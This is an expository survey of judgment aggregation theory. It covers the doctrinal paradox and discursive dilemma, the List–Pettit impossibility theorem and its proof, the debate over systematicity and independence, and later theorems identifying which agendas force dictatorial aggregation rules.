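# Judgment aggregation and the irreducibility of group attitudes

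## The discursive dilemma

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into group judgments. Courts, committees, company boards and political parties do this routinely. The field took shape in the early 2000s, when philosophers and economists applied the mathematical theory of voting to a puzzle from American legal scholarship. The puzzle is that members who each hold consistent views can commit their group to a contradiction by voting on each question in turn.

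The standard example is a contract case before three judges. By law the defendant is liable if and only if two things are true: the parties had a valid contract, and the defendant's conduct breached it. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, imagined that the judges divide like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
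| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons consistently. Judges 1 and 2 each find one element missing and so find no liability, while Judge 3 finds both elements present and so finds the defendant liable. The court can turn these views into a verdict in two ways, and the verdict depends on which it uses. Under the premise-based procedure, the court votes on each premise and accepts the conclusion that follows from the results. Two of the three judges find a contract and two find a breach, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the court votes only on liability, and the defendant wins by two votes to one.

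This can happen because different people make up the two majorities. Judges 1 and 3 accept the contract, judges 2 and 3 accept the breach, and only Judge 3 is in both majorities. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes a workplace in which nobody is in every majority. The employees, who own the company, must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They are to give it up if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

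| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, yet all three workers reject the sacrifice. If they follow the premise-based procedure, they will adopt a plan that none of them supports.

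Majorities can accept every premise while all members reject the conclusion only if there are at least three premises. If all *n* members reject the conclusion, each must reject at least one premise, so there are at least *n* votes against premises in total. A premise accepted by a majority has fewer than *n*/2 votes against it, so two such premises have fewer than *n* between them, but three can have *n* or more. With more premises, the majorities can be larger. If ten members vote on ten premises and each rejects a different one, every premise passes by nine votes to one, but no member accepts the conclusion.

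### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

The contract case contains two problems that writers often treat as one. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing them in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*.

The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two procedures, in which voting on the premises gives one verdict and voting on the conclusion gives the other. Stating it requires distinguishing the premises from the conclusion and taking the legal rule that connects them as given.

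The discursive dilemma is a contradiction among the judgments that majorities support. Mongin displays it by treating the legal rule as one more proposition for the judges to vote on. All three accept it. Write *v* for "there was a valid contract", *b* for "there was a breach" and *d* for "the defendant is liable". A court that follows the majority on everything then accepts

*v*, *b*, *d* ↔ (*v* ∧ *b*), and ¬*d*,

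where ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". These four propositions cannot all be true. List and Pettit reach the same result with fewer propositions by writing the conclusion simply as "P and Q": a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority denies that P and Q are both true.

The contract case combines two problems that can occur separately. A court that only ever counts votes on liability issues a single verdict and does not contradict itself, even though the other procedure would have given the opposite verdict. Majority judgments can also contradict each other when none of them serves as a conclusion. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic example in 1785. Three voters rank three candidates, the first in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Majorities then hold that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is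 better than A. These judgments cannot all be true, but none is a premise for the others in the way that breach is a premise for liability, so there are no two procedures to compare.

The discursive dilemma is therefore the better starting point for a general theory. As Mongin (2018) observes in *Judgment Aggregation*, it removes the need to sort propositions into premises and conclusions, which can be difficult. One can ask instead when a group's judgments are inconsistent even though each member's judgments are consistent. List and Pettit took this approach to their impossibility theorem, which extends the problem from majority voting to a class of voting procedures.

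Mongin thinks that the discursive dilemma leaves out a feature of the legal cases. Judges do not vote on the law of contract in the way they vote on whether somebody broke a promise, and a rule of law may be closer to a command than to a statement that is true or false. This is a fair objection about courts, but it has less force in the workplace case, where the workers may have adopted the three conditions by their own resolution.

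Pettit chose the word "dilemma" because he saw a forced choice. A group can let its view on each question follow its members' votes on that question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. To stay consistent, it can overrule the majority on a premise instead of on the conclusion. The court, for example, could keep the majority's findings that the contract was valid and that the defendant is not liable, and infer that there was no breach, even though two judges found one. That would be odd for a court, but a committee or a party might well reason backwards in this way from a conclusion it is sure of.

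### Origins

The logical point is as old as Condorcet's voting paradox, since Condorcet had already described majority preferences that run in a circle as an "inconsistent system" of propositions. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds earlier versions of the discursive dilemma in work by Vacca (1922) and Guilbaud (1952). Guilbaud, a French scholar of social mathematics, wrote just after the economist Kenneth Arrow published his theorem on combining preferences, and extended the problem from preferences to opinions of every kind. According to Mongin, he avoided general proofs, so it is hard to say exactly how much he established, and List and Pettit did not know of his work when they wrote theirs.

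The work that led to the present field began in law. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication treated judging as a solitary act, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. They distinguished preferences from judgments and held that courts aggregate judgments. Two diners can prefer different foods without either being wrong, but if one believes that meat is healthier than fish and the other believes the reverse, at least one of them is wrong and both have a reason to think again.

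Kornhauser and Sager also argued that a panel will decide like cases alike so long as each of its judges does. They called a body of law coherent if its parts fit together as the expression of a unified view, and argued that judges who are each coherent can jointly produce law that is not. Near the end of the article, they described a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury, either of which would be enough to overturn the conviction. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager called this a "paradoxical outcome".

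Mongin holds that the doctrinal paradox is absent from the 1986 article and first appeared in a paper that Kornhauser published alone in 1992. He is right about the name and the general definition, but the pattern of votes does appear in the criminal appeal. The contract case followed in 1993 as a toy example, because the real cases were too intricate to show the paradox clearly.

In 2001 Pettit argued that the problem faces any group whose members reason together from shared considerations, such as a promotions committee or a church. Replying in *The Many as One* (2004), Kornhauser and Sager agreed that the pattern can arise in any group of three or more people whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones, but denied that it always matters. Suppose that three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is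 better. Jane thinks the rib restaurant has better food, but she wants the bistro because it is round the corner. Lisa wants the rib restaurant because she thinks its food is better. If the friends voted first on the criterion, quality would win, and if they then voted on which restaurant has the better food, the rib restaurant would win. Yet two of the three want to go to the bistro, and it would be bizarre to overrule them because of the votes on their reasons. The friends are pooling preferences and owe nobody a joint justification, whereas a court does owe one, as does a committee that has to apply stated criteria.

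### The basic terms

Judgments in this theory are binary, so a person either accepts a proposition or does not, without degrees of confidence.

The *agenda* is the set of propositions a group has to judge, together with their negations. With the legal rule included, the court's agenda has eight members: the propositions that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, that the defendant is liable, and that the defendant is liable if and only if there was both a valid contract and a breach, plus the negation of each.

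A *judgment set* consists of the propositions on the agenda that a person or group accepts. Judge 1's judgment set contains *v*, ¬*b*, ¬*d* and the legal rule. It is consistent, because all four could be true together, and complete, because for every proposition on the agenda it contains either that proposition or its negation. A judge may accept neither that there was a breach nor that there was none, in which case her judgment set is incomplete.

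A *profile* is a list giving one judgment set for each member. The three judges' rows in the first table, with the legal rule added to each, make up one profile. An *aggregation rule* is a function that assigns the group a judgment set for every possible profile. A judge who accepts the legal rule can accept or reject each of the two premises, which gives four combinations. Each combination fixes her view on liability, so three such judges can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. Majority voting on every proposition is one aggregation rule, and always adopting Judge 3's judgment set is another.

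*Collective rationality* is the requirement that the group's judgment set be consistent and complete, so that it settles every question on the agenda without contradiction. An aggregation rule must meet this requirement on every profile, so the single profile in the first table is enough to show that majority voting fails it. Deferring to Judge 3 always meets it, as long as Judge 3 is consistent and complete, but then the other two judges have no influence on the result.

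### Judgments made over time

Many groups never vote on premises, and their members agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that such groups can still face the dilemma, because their past decisions come to serve as premises for later ones.

List and Pettit illustrate this with a political party. In January the party announces, on a majority vote, that it will cut taxes if it wins office. In June it announces, again on a majority vote, that it will raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the two earlier announcements bear on the answer, since the money must come from somewhere. Pettit later attached votes to a close variant, in which the party resolves in March not to raise taxes, resolves in June to spend more on defence, and in September considers spending more on other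 things as well:

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | no | yes | no (cut it) |
| Member B | no | no (cut it) | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member's budget balances. A would pay for more defence spending by cutting other programmes, B would cut defence to spend more on other programmes, and C would raise taxes to pay for both. If the party follows the majority at every meeting, it will promise to spend more on both without new taxes, which is a contradiction unless it is willing to borrow. No single meeting produced the contradiction, and by September the party has made the first two promises public.

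In September the party can vote as usual and contradict itself, treat the first two decisions as binding and refuse the extra spending that two of its three members want, or go back on one of its earlier promises. If it treats past decisions as binding, the outcome depends on the order of the votes. Had the same three members voted on the two kinds of spending first and on taxes in September, they would have committed themselves to a tax rise that two of them oppose.

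Pettit argues that a party cannot leave such contradictions unresolved, because conflicting policies do not advance a common purpose and voters would stop taking the party seriously. It also cannot make a habit of revoking its promises, for much the same reason. He allows that a group may occasionally live with an inconsistency, openly or otherwise, but claims that it cannot do so as a general practice and still be an effective agent.

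A *group agent* is an organized group that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them coherently enough for others to treat it as an agent. Pettit applies the same standard to a group as to a single person. An agent tends to give up a belief when it meets evidence against it. If it believes *p* and learns that *p* implies *q*, it comes to believe *q* or else revises one of its other beliefs. If it wants some result and believes that a certain act would bring it about, it tends to perform the act, other things being equal. Three judges who happen to share a train carriage are not a group agent, but they may be one when they sit as a court, because they then have a common task, a procedure for reaching judgments and the power to act on them. Whether they are one depends largely on the procedure. If they followed the majority on every proposition, they would hold that the defendant had met both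 conditions for liability and that these conditions are sufficient, yet find him not liable.

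## The List–Pettit theorem and its proof

Following the majority on each question can lead a group into contradictions. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a whole class of other voting rules also fails, including rules that require two-thirds support to accept a proposition. They identified three features of majority voting and showed that every aggregation rule with those features fails on at least one profile.

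The agenda in their theorem contains at least P, Q and P ∧ Q, together with the negation of each. In the contract case, P is the finding of a contract, Q the finding of a breach, and P ∧ Q the finding of liability. The theorem is this:

> If a group has at least two members and an agenda of this kind, no aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set.

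### The conditions

Let J₁, …, Jₙ be the judgment sets of the *n* members and F the aggregation rule, so that F(J₁, …, Jₙ) is the group's judgment set.

*Universal domain* requires F to give a result for every profile in which each member's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. The smallest agenda contains only the six propositions just listed. Each member then has four possible judgment sets, as the judges did, so F has to handle 4ⁿ profiles.

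*Anonymity* requires that F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(K₁, …, Kₙ) whenever K₁, …, Kₙ is a reordering of J₁, …, Jₙ. If two judges swapped all their opinions, the court's judgments would not change.

To state *systematicity*, we record the votes on a proposition as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 in place *i* if member *i* accepts it and a 0 if she does not. Systematicity requires a single function *f* that assigns 1 or 0 to every such string, such that on every profile the group accepts a proposition exactly when *f* assigns 1 to its string. In the contract case, the votes on whether there was a contract give the string 101. If *f* assigns 1 to 101, the court must accept every proposition that judges 1 and 3 accept and judge 2 does not, whatever it is about.

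*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) splits this condition into independence and neutrality. Independence means that the group's view of a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. Neutrality means that the group treats all propositions alike. A rule that satisfies only independence could use a different lookup table for each proposition.

The other three conditions apply to the group's judgment set. Completeness means the same as before. List and Pettit call a set *consistent* if it does not contain both a proposition and its negation, and *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from those already in the set.

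A set of propositions can be consistent in this sense even if they cannot all be true. List and Pettit point out in a note that the set {P, P → Q, ¬Q}, where → means "if … then", passes the test, because no proposition in it is the negation of another. The majority judgments in the contract case, P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q), pass for the same reason. When the number of members is odd, majority voting always produces a complete set that is consistent in this weak sense, because exactly one of any proposition and its negation gets more than half the votes. If the theorem required only completeness and weak consistency, majority voting would be a counterexample.

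Together with deductive closure, the weak consistency test rules out every inconsistent set. If the propositions in a set cannot all be true, then in classical logic everything follows from them. A deductively closed set of that kind would therefore contain the whole agenda, including both P and ¬P, and would fail the weak test. Mongin instead defines consistency in the ordinary, strong sense and observes that closure then follows from consistency and completeness. If P followed from a complete set that did not contain it, the set would have to contain ¬P and so would be inconsistent. On either definition, the theorem is about collective rationality.

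### The proof

List wrote the proof, which supposes that some rule F meets all the conditions and derives a contradiction. It has two steps.

The first step shows that two propositions with the same number of supporters get the same verdict, even if their supporters are different people. By systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on its string of votes. If members exchange judgment sets, the ones and zeros in the string change places, but by anonymity the verdict stays the same. So *f* must give the same value to 110, 101 and 011, and in general to any two strings with the same number of ones.

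The second step finds a profile on which no such rule can succeed:

| | P | Q | P ∧ Q | ¬(P ∧ Q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Members 4, 6, 8, … | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Members 5, 7, 9, … | no | no | no | yes |

A group of two uses the first two rows, a group of three uses the first three, and so on. Each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, so universal domain requires F to give a result.

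The proof begins with a group of three members. Members 1 and 2 accept P, members 1 and 3 accept Q, and members 2 and 3 accept ¬(P ∧ Q). Each of these propositions has two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them.

Suppose the group accepts P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q). P ∧ Q follows from P and Q, so by deductive closure the group also accepts P ∧ Q. Accepting both P ∧ Q and ¬(P ∧ Q) violates consistency.

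Suppose instead that the group accepts none of them. Since it does not accept ¬(P ∧ Q), completeness requires it to accept P ∧ Q. P follows from P ∧ Q, so by deductive closure it also accepts P, which contradicts the supposition.

Majority voting fails in the first way, and minority voting fails in the second. Under minority voting, the group accepts whatever fewer than half its members accept. On this profile, it would accept P ∧ Q, ¬P and ¬Q, because only one member accepts each. Nobody would recommend such a rule, but the theorem covers it because it satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity.

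With five members, member 4 accepts both P and Q and member 5 accepts neither. Members 1, 2 and 4 then support P, members 1, 3 and 4 support Q, and members 2, 3 and 5 support ¬(P ∧ Q). Each proposition has three supporters, so the argument applies as before. Each further pair of members adds one supporter to each proposition, because the even-numbered member accepts both P and Q and the odd-numbered member accepts neither. In a group of any odd size *n* ≥ 3, each proposition therefore has (*n* + 1)/2 supporters.

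The proof is easier when *n* is even. In a group of two, member 1 accepts P ∧ Q and member 2 accepts its negation. In a group of four, members 1 and 4 accept P ∧ Q and members 2 and 3 accept its negation. The two propositions always have *n*/2 supporters each, so the group must accept both or neither. Accepting both is inconsistent and accepting neither is incomplete, which finishes the proof.

The theorem is interesting because of the odd case. The even case shows little about connected questions, since it requires only two people who disagree about a single proposition and does not use deductive closure. List and Pettit anticipated the objection that their theorem might be a mere consequence of ties, and answered that it also holds for odd numbers of people, where no proposition can tie with its negation.

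The odd case depends on how the agenda connects P and Q. The proof carries over to agendas that use "P or Q" or "if P then Q" in place of P ∧ Q, because "P or Q" is equivalent to the negation of "¬P and ¬Q", and "if P then Q" to the negation of "P and ¬Q". The result fails for "if and only if", so List and Pettit's claim in a note that other connectives would give a similar result is too broad.

Suppose that three members judge P, Q and P ↔ Q, and that the group accepts a proposition whenever an odd number of members accept it. Each consistent member rejects either none or exactly two of these propositions, so the total number of rejections is even. The group rejects exactly those propositions that an odd number of members reject. Since the total is even, the group must also reject either none or two, so its judgments are always consistent. The rule is absurd, because one more vote for a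 proposition can make the group reject it, but it satisfies every condition of the theorem. Whether a group can avoid the impossibility therefore depends partly on which connected questions it faces, and later theorems establish exactly how.

### What each condition contributes

The proof uses very little of universal domain. With three members, it needs only the profile in the table and the other five ways of distributing the same judgment sets among the members. Majority voting produces a contradiction on only these six of the 64 possible profiles, so the theorem does not imply that a group will usually run into trouble. But a group cannot rule trouble out in advance unless it can rule out a perfectly ordinary disagreement, in which one member accepts both premises and two others each accept a different one. List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable", and they seem to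 be right for a standing committee that cannot choose its members' opinions.

List and Pettit concede that few real people have judgment sets as orderly as the theorem assumes. This idealization makes the theorem stronger, because a rule that fails when all members are consistent will still fail if it must also handle inconsistent ones.

Anonymity lets the proof count votes without tracking who cast them. Without this condition, the group could satisfy all the others by always deferring to one member. Merely banning dictators instead would not do much to avoid the impossibility. Mongin reports that Pauly and van Hees later proved the theorem under that weaker condition.

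The proof relies most on systematicity, which lets us infer the group's judgment on one proposition from its judgment on another. The contradiction comes from comparing P and Q with ¬(P ∧ Q). These are different kinds of claim with different supporters, but systematicity and anonymity together require the group to treat them alike.

Without neutrality, the impossibility disappears on the smallest agenda. Suppose a court accepts P, Q or P ∧ Q only if all its judges do, and otherwise accepts the negation. The judges all accept P ∧ Q exactly when they all accept P and all accept Q, so the court never contradicts itself on this agenda. In the contract case it would find no valid contract, no breach and no liability. The rule satisfies universal domain and anonymity, and its results are complete, consistent and deductively closed. It also satisfies independence, since the court looks only at the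 votes on the proposition in question. It violates only neutrality, because the court needs every vote to accept P but only one to accept ¬P.

That asymmetry is familiar from law, where a burden of proof makes it harder to establish a claim than to defeat it. Systematicity rules out every burden of proof because it requires the group to decide a proposition and its negation by the same function, as *Applying Fourier Analysis to Judgment Aggregation* (2018) makes explicit. The court's rule is not attractive in general, since a single judge can overturn a finding that all her colleagues accept. It can also become inconsistent if the agenda grows. If P ∧ ¬Q is added, and all the judges accept P but disagree about Q, the court will accept P and ¬Q but reject their conjunction. Later theorems show that on richer agendas, independence is enough for the impossibility, even without neutrality.

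### The dispute over systematicity

List and Pettit defend systematicity as a kind of even-handedness. Just as anonymity requires the group to treat its members alike, systematicity requires it to treat propositions alike, so that if majority support is enough for one proposition, it is enough for another. They present systematicity as more controversial than the other two conditions, and in a note they call it "undeniably a demanding condition".

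In the same note, List and Pettit proposed a weaker version, which would require equal treatment only for propositions with the same logical form. The group would have to treat P and Q alike but could treat P ∧ Q differently. They left it to future research whether the impossibility would survive. It does not survive on the smallest agenda, because the court that requires unanimity for P, Q and P ∧ Q treats propositions of the same form alike and never contradicts itself.

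The parallel between members and propositions is the weak point of their defence. A judge can complain if her vote counts for less than her colleague's, but nobody is wronged when a court demands more support for one finding than for another. Mongin says that systematicity has "no normative standing" and that its only advantages are technical. His main objection is that it forces a group to ignore what propositions mean. A court that upheld a parking fine on the votes of judges 1 and 3 would have to uphold a life sentence on the same votes. He concludes that groups face a trilemma between systematicity and the two elements of Pettit's dilemma, collective rationality and responsiveness to members. List and Pettit had presented the theorem as a formal version of the dilemma, but Mongin reads it as a correction, since neither of Pettit's demands requires treating propositions alike.

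Chapman (2002) raised an earlier objection from legal theory in *Rational Aggregation*. He argues that judgments have a logical structure that preferences lack, and that this structure gives some votes priority over others. A judge holds that the defendant is liable because there was a contract and a breach, so on this view the votes on contract and breach should come first. Systematicity rules out this priority because it treats the vote on the conclusion the same way as the votes on the reasons for it. The argument is convincing for a common-law court, which must decide on stated grounds. It is less useful for a group whose members disagree about which propositions are the reasons and which is the conclusion.

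After these objections, researchers soon set systematicity aside as too strong, according to *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016). Most later theorems assume only independence, but Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, calls that condition "strong and not very plausible" too.

One reason for doubt appears in a companion paper by List and Pettit. A rule that satisfies independence and anonymity can depend only on the number of votes for and against each proposition.

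Three judges who each contradict themselves could produce the same totals as in the contract case. All three accept the legal rule, but two find both a contract and a breach and deny that the defendant is liable, while the third finds neither but holds him liable. An aggregation rule that depends only on the totals must treat the two courts alike, even though the original judges are all consistent.

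List and Pettit offer two readings of this result. On the first, independence and anonymity are reasonable demands, and the example explains where the paradox comes from. On the second, a rule that discards all evidence of whether the members are consistent was unlikely to produce a consistent group, and it was a mistake to ask for one. The mathematician Donald Saari had already argued for the second reading in the case of preferences, where the corresponding condition appears in Arrow's theorem. His argument explains why the failure is unsurprising, but not how a group should use the discarded evidence. Any rule that does use it will sometimes change the group's view of one proposition because members changed their minds about another.

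List and Pettit warn against reading the theorem as a proof that democratic aggregation is impossible. The premise-based procedure, for example, satisfies universal domain and anonymity and keeps a three-judge court consistent in every contract case of this kind. It violates systematicity because it disregards the judges' votes on liability. Someone who agrees with Chapman that those votes never deserved equal standing will see no loss in that.

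## Which sets of connected questions make consistent aggregation impossible

List and Pettit's theorem assumes systematicity, which few writers still defend, and covers only agendas that contain two propositions and a suitable compound of them. It therefore leaves open whether a group could aggregate consistently by giving up systematicity or by considering other agendas. Between 2002 and 2010, further theorems showed that giving up systematicity often does not help, and they identified exactly which agendas make consistent aggregation impossible.

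*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) traces how the conditions changed. Pauly and van Hees first replaced anonymity with a ban on dictatorship. They and the economist Franz Dietrich then weakened systematicity to independence. On somewhat richer agendas, the only rules left were dictatorships and constant rules, which give the same judgments whatever the members think. Later theorems exclude constant rules by requiring *unanimity preservation*, which means that the group accepts whatever all its members accept.

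Independence is easier to defend than systematicity. Mongin, though critical of the condition, notes that it prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the group's view of one proposition by adding or removing others. Another defence is Dietrich and List's proof that a rule stops members from changing the group's judgment on a proposition to match their own by misreporting their views if and only if it is independent and *monotonic*. A rule is monotonic if extra support for a proposition that the group accepts never makes the group reject it.

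Earlier authors had picked an agenda and shown that certain conditions cannot all be met on it. The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe instead fixed the conditions and asked which agendas make them incompatible. Their theorems therefore also identify the agendas on which a group can meet all the conditions.

### Majority voting and the median property

Whether majority voting can produce inconsistent group judgments depends on the size of the minimally inconsistent sets in the agenda. The propositions in such a set cannot all be true together, but they could be if any one were removed. The set {P, Q, ¬(P ∧ Q)} is an example, because P and Q can both be true, and ¬(P ∧ Q) is consistent with either one alone.

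Majority voting fails on this set because three people can each reject a different proposition in it. One rejects P, another rejects Q, and the third accepts both and so rejects ¬(P ∧ Q). Each person is consistent, since each accepts only two of the three propositions. But two of the three people accept each proposition, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set. These are the votes in the contract case.

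The same method works for any minimally inconsistent set with three or more members. Each voter rejects one of the same three propositions and accepts everything else in the set. In a group of 2*m* + 1 people, *m* reject the first proposition, *m* reject the second and one rejects the third, so a majority still accepts every proposition in the set.

If two propositions cannot both be true, they cannot both win majorities among consistent people, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one person, who would have to accept both. An agenda has the *median property* if each of its minimally inconsistent sets has exactly two members. As List and Puppe (2007) explain in *Judgment aggregation: a survey*, majority voting among an odd number of people, which rules out ties, is always consistent and complete if and only if the agenda has this property.

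*Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (Szegedy and Xu, 2018) gives an example of connected questions on which majority voting is always consistent. A jury votes on whether the suspect had a knife and whether the suspect was the murderer, and everybody agrees that the murderer must have had a knife. Apart from the pairs formed by a proposition and its negation, the only minimally inconsistent set consists of the propositions that the suspect was the murderer and that the suspect had no knife. Every juror who votes for murder also votes for the knife, so if a majority votes for murder, a majority also votes for the knife.

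Condorcet's voting paradox follows from the recipe for sets of three. If rankings must be transitive, the claims that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A form a minimally inconsistent set. Each of Condorcet's three voters rejects exactly one of them.

Nehring and Puppe proved that on any agenda without the median property, the only systematic and monotonic rules that satisfy universal domain and collective rationality are dictatorships. If majority voting can give inconsistent answers to a group's questions, switching to another rule that treats all propositions alike will not help, unless the group is willing to let extra votes for a proposition cause its rejection.

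### The canonical theorem

A group that accepts only independence can use different rules for different propositions, so the propositions on the agenda must be more richly connected before dictatorship is the only rule left. Two properties of agendas describe these connections.

A proposition *p* *conditionally entails* *q* if *p*, together with some other propositions on the agenda, implies *q*, and those other propositions are compatible with *p* and also with ¬*q*. For example, P conditionally entails P ∧ Q, with Q as the extra premise. A conditional entailment from *p* to *q* exists whenever *p* and ¬*q* are distinct members of a minimally inconsistent set. An agenda is *path-connected*, or "totally blocked", if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other.

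An agenda has the *even-number negation* property if it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members. The set {P, Q, ¬(P ∧ Q)} is an example. Negating P and Q gives {¬P, ¬Q, ¬(P ∧ Q)}, whose members can all be true.

Mongin calls the main result of the field its "canonical theorem". In Nehring and Puppe's version, path-connectedness is enough:

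If an agenda is path-connected, every aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence, unanimity preservation and monotonicity is a dictatorship. If it is not path-connected, some non-dictatorial rule also satisfies these conditions.

Arrow's theorem about preferences does not assume monotonicity, so it was natural to ask what happens without it. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, gave the answer:

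If an agenda is path-connected and has the even-number negation property, every aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation is a dictatorship. If the agenda lacks either property and the group has at least three members, some non-dictatorial rule satisfies these conditions.

Dietrich and List independently proved the first half of this version. List's sketch of the proof uses *winning coalitions*. A set of members is a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. Under independence, the winning coalitions for each proposition fully determine the rule.

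The proof first shows that a coalition that wins for *p* also wins for any *q* that *p* conditionally entails. Suppose coalition C wins for *p*, and *p* implies *q* given some extra premises. Let everybody accept the extra premises, the members of C accept *p* and *q*, and everybody else reject both. The group accepts the extra premises because they are unanimous, and it accepts *p* because C wins for *p*. To stay consistent, it must accept *q*, although only C supports *q*. By independence, C therefore wins for *q* on every profile.

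On a path-connected agenda, independence and unanimity preservation therefore give all propositions the same winning coalitions. This restores neutrality, the part of systematicity that allowed no burden of proof. A group with such an agenda may want to demand more support for one finding than for another, but rejecting systematicity doesn't allow this if the group keeps the other two conditions.

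The next step shows that a winning coalition still wins when it gains members. Nehring and Puppe assume this as monotonicity, but Dokow and Holzman have to derive it from even-number negation. Take a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate two of its members, *p* and *q*, and let D be a larger coalition containing a winning coalition C. Suppose the members of C reject only *q* from the set, the other members of D reject both *p* and *q*, and everybody outside D rejects only *p*. Exactly C accepts *p*, so the group accepts *p*, and it accepts the rest of the set unanimously. To be consistent, it must then reject *q*. Exactly the members of D reject *q*, so D wins too.

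The remaining step is to show that the overlap of any two winning coalitions, C and D, also wins. The proof uses the same pattern of judgments that made majority voting inconsistent. A path-connected agenda always has a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members, including *p*, *q* and *r*. From this set, people in both coalitions reject only *r*, those in C but not D reject only *q*, and everybody else rejects only *p*. Exactly C accepts *p*, and everybody in D accepts *q*, so the group accepts both. It must therefore reject *r*. Only the overlap rejects *r*, so the overlap is a winning coalition.

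Suppose the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also win. Under majority rule with three voters, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} all win. The first two overlap in {1}, so voter 1 would have to win alone. But {1} and {2, 3} have no members in common, so the empty coalition would also win, and the group would accept propositions that everybody rejects. To avoid this, a rule must have at least one person, *i*, who belongs to every winning coalition. Every coalition that includes *i* must then win. If one lost, the people outside it would win without *i*, because the group must accept either a proposition or its negation. So a coalition wins exactly when *i* is in it, which makes *i* a dictator.

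### Three agendas

The table shows how the properties combine in the jury's two questions and three other agendas. Its last column lists the independent rules that preserve unanimity and satisfy universal domain and collective rationality.

| Agenda | Median property? | Path-connected? | Even-number negation? | Rules that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knife, murderer | yes | no | yes | majority voting, among others |
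| P, Q, P ∧ Q | no | no | yes | rules that give some or all members a veto |
| P, Q, P ↔ Q | no | yes | no | counting whether an odd number accept |
| Rankings of three or more options | no | yes | yes | dictatorship only |

On the agenda of P, Q and P ∧ Q, chains of arrows can lead from accepting one proposition to rejecting another, but never from rejecting to accepting. Apart from the pairs of a proposition and its own negation, the minimally inconsistent sets are {P, Q, ¬(P ∧ Q)}, {P ∧ Q, ¬P} and {P ∧ Q, ¬Q}. An arrow from ¬P to Q, for example, would require a set that contains both ¬P and ¬Q, and there is none. The group can therefore make acceptance harder than rejection, as the court does when it accepts each of the three propositions only if all its judges do. This rule also preserves unanimity, so the canonical theorem's impossibility result does not hold for this agenda.

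List and Puppe report that on agendas where the premises settle the conclusion, every independent and monotonic rule that preserves unanimity is *oligarchic*, meaning that the group keeps a default position on each proposition unless every member of a fixed set agrees to depart from it. On the agenda of P, Q and P ∧ Q, the default is to reject all three. If the fixed set has one member, the rule is a dictatorship, and if the rule is anonymous, the set must include everyone. A court that wants an independent rule that treats its judges equally therefore has to let each judge block any finding.

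Even this escape works only if the judges do not vote on the law. Mongin shows that the agenda becomes path-connected, and has the even-number negation property, once the judges also vote on the legal rule. Suppose a judge rejects the rule that the defendant is liable if and only if there was both a contract and a breach. In standard logic, she must then hold that one side of the rule is true and the other false. If she also finds that there was no contract, she must conclude that the defendant is liable. This inference leads from a rejection to an acceptance, and dictatorship is then the only aggregation rule left. The inference is strange, because a judge who rejects a rule of contract law normally prefers some other rule and does not think that people without contracts are liable. Whether the impossibility result applies to such a court therefore depends on how one interprets "if and only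 if".

Some agendas that are not path-connected still allow only unattractive rules. Suppose a committee must rank three job candidates and, separately, three sites for a new office. No chain connects the two problems, so the theorem allows a rule under which one member dictates the first ranking and another dictates the second. Nehring and Puppe also show when anonymous rules, which treat all members equally, are possible. Such rules can meet the conditions of their theorem for groups of every size if and only if no proposition has chains leading to its negation and back. The agenda of P, Q and P ∧ Q satisfies this requirement, but the committee's agenda does not.

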